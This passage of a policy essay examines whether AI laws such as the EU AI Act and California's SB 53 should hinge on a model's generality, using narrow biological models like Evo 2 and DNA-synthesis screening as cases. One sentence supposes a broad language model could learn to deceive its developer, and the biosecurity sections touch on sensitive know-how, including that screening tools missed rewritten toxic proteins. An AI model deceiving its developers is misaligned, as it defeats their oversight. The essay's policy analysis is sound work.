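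The component rule would also cover a transcription model that hospitals and courts build into their software. That is probably a good thing. A hospital needs to know how often the model gets drug names wrong because it relies on a model that another company built, regardless of how many tasks the model can do.

### Abilities nobody has listed

Rules based on compute or company spending can cover unlisted abilities just as well as rules based on generality, so a law does not strictly need to test a system's breadth to cover them.

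Breadth may still be a useful sign of where surprises are likely. A weather model might be unexpectedly good at predicting floods, but it is hard to see how it could learn to deceive its developer. A language model trained on most of the internet could have learned almost anything people write about. Generality is therefore a sensible reason to examine a model more closely, although it does not show what to look for.

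How much this helps depends on the duties the law imposes. The EU's definition of "systemic risk" includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so it can cover a new kind of danger. SB 53's short list of catastrophic risks leaves out much of what a broad model might unexpectedly do.

A test of breadth can exclude a dangerous model. Suppose the flaw-finding model is as good at hacking as the best model in the world but can do little else. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as having systemic risk only if the model is general-purpose, so it could not designate this one. California's legislators saw part of the problem when they wrote in their law's opening findings that foundation models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risk and need new legislation. They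 did not mention models that are dangerous but narrow.

As a fairly simple substitute, legislators could let officials designate any model with a listed dangerous ability, however narrow the model is, and keep some broad trigger for all other models.

### Naming the target of a superintelligence ban

Generality is hardest to replace in a ban on superintelligence. Supporters want to stop a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, which is a matter of breadth as well as skill. A ban on any AI that outperforms all humans at a single task would prohibit the chess program Stockfish.

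A ban on superintelligence could not define its target by listing output types, because a superintelligence and a customer-service chatbot could both write text. Listing uses would not work either, because the ban's supporters fear what such a system would do without being asked.

Exempting named kinds of model from a ban would still require a test of generality. Suppose a treaty banned training above a fixed amount of compute but exempted weather models, protein models and other named kinds. Developers could abuse each exemption, for example by training a model on weather records and most of the internet and calling it a weather model. Inspectors would have to check that the model could do nothing else.

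They would do better to inspect the training data. A model trained only on temperatures, pressures and wind speeds could not have learned to write a computer virus. The exemption could therefore apply to models trained solely on listed kinds of scientific data, and inspectors could check the records. This resembles the "broad data set" condition in SB 53, except that the developer would have to prove the data set is narrow. It would handle the exemptions reasonably well, but the treaty would still need words about breadth to state its purpose and cover evasions.

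### Narrow biological models

The weather model represents harmless narrow systems. The protein-design model is the harder case because it might be dangerous, yet a test of generality treats it the same way as the weather model. Training it with 2 × 10^23 operations would cost about $225,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

Schwab and colleagues list real help with chemical and biological weapons among the risks that "narrow and task-specific systems do not carry". Research on specialised biological models casts doubt on this as a general rule. Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Later that year, King and colleagues used Evo 2 and its predecessor to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria (*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*). Sixteen of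 the designs worked when the researchers built them in the laboratory.

Those viruses cannot infect people, and the researchers were experts who started from one of the best-studied viruses in biology. Evo 2's developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. So the experiment is no evidence that an amateur could design a pandemic virus. But it does show that a model that cannot hold a conversation can help make a working virus. Evo 2 is also free to download, so others can train it further on the excluded data.

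Whether Evo 2 counts as general is debatable. Its developers call it a foundation model, and it can predict the effects of mutations and design genes. A biologist might see a wide range of distinct tasks, while a lawyer might see one task, modelling DNA. Deleting the generality wording from California's SB 53 would not bring Evo 2 under the law for now, because its training used too little compute. The model has 40 billion parameters, so the usual formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly 2% of the law's threshold.

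The wording may even weaken SB 53's treatment of chatbots. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A free protein-design model could count as such a source if it is too narrow to be a foundation model. If a frontier chatbot then produced a dangerous design that the free model could also produce, the chatbot's developer could argue that its model added no catastrophic risk. Legislators presumably had textbooks and websites in mind. They could close the gap by changing "a foundation model" to "an AI model" in that one place.

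If the EU deleted the generality wording, its rules would cover the protein model, but most of the duties they impose would not reduce the model's risks. A copyright policy, for example, does not stop anyone from using the model to design a toxin. The rules would also cover the weather model, adding paperwork for a harmless program.

A rule aimed at biology would separate the biological models from the weather model. President Biden's revoked order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological data, which would have covered both Evo 2 and the invented protein model but not the weather model. Reviving that threshold would give officials a list of developers to question, although some risky tools probably fall far below it. Legislators could then require those developers to test for particular abilities, such as redesigning a known toxin, without first deciding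 how many other things their models can do.

Another approach regulates the step where a design becomes a physical object, rather than the model. Most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, many of which screen orders for dangerous sequences. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed requiring institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The requirement would apply whether the design came from a chatbot, a narrow model or a person with a textbook.

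Screening tools have to be updated as the models improve, though. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tools could not reliably recognise dangerous proteins that had been rewritten with freely available design software. The tests were done on computers, so nobody knows how many of the rewritten proteins would have been toxic. Updates to the tools greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work. A customer turned away by one company can still try another that does not screen, which is an argument for applying the rule to every supplier.
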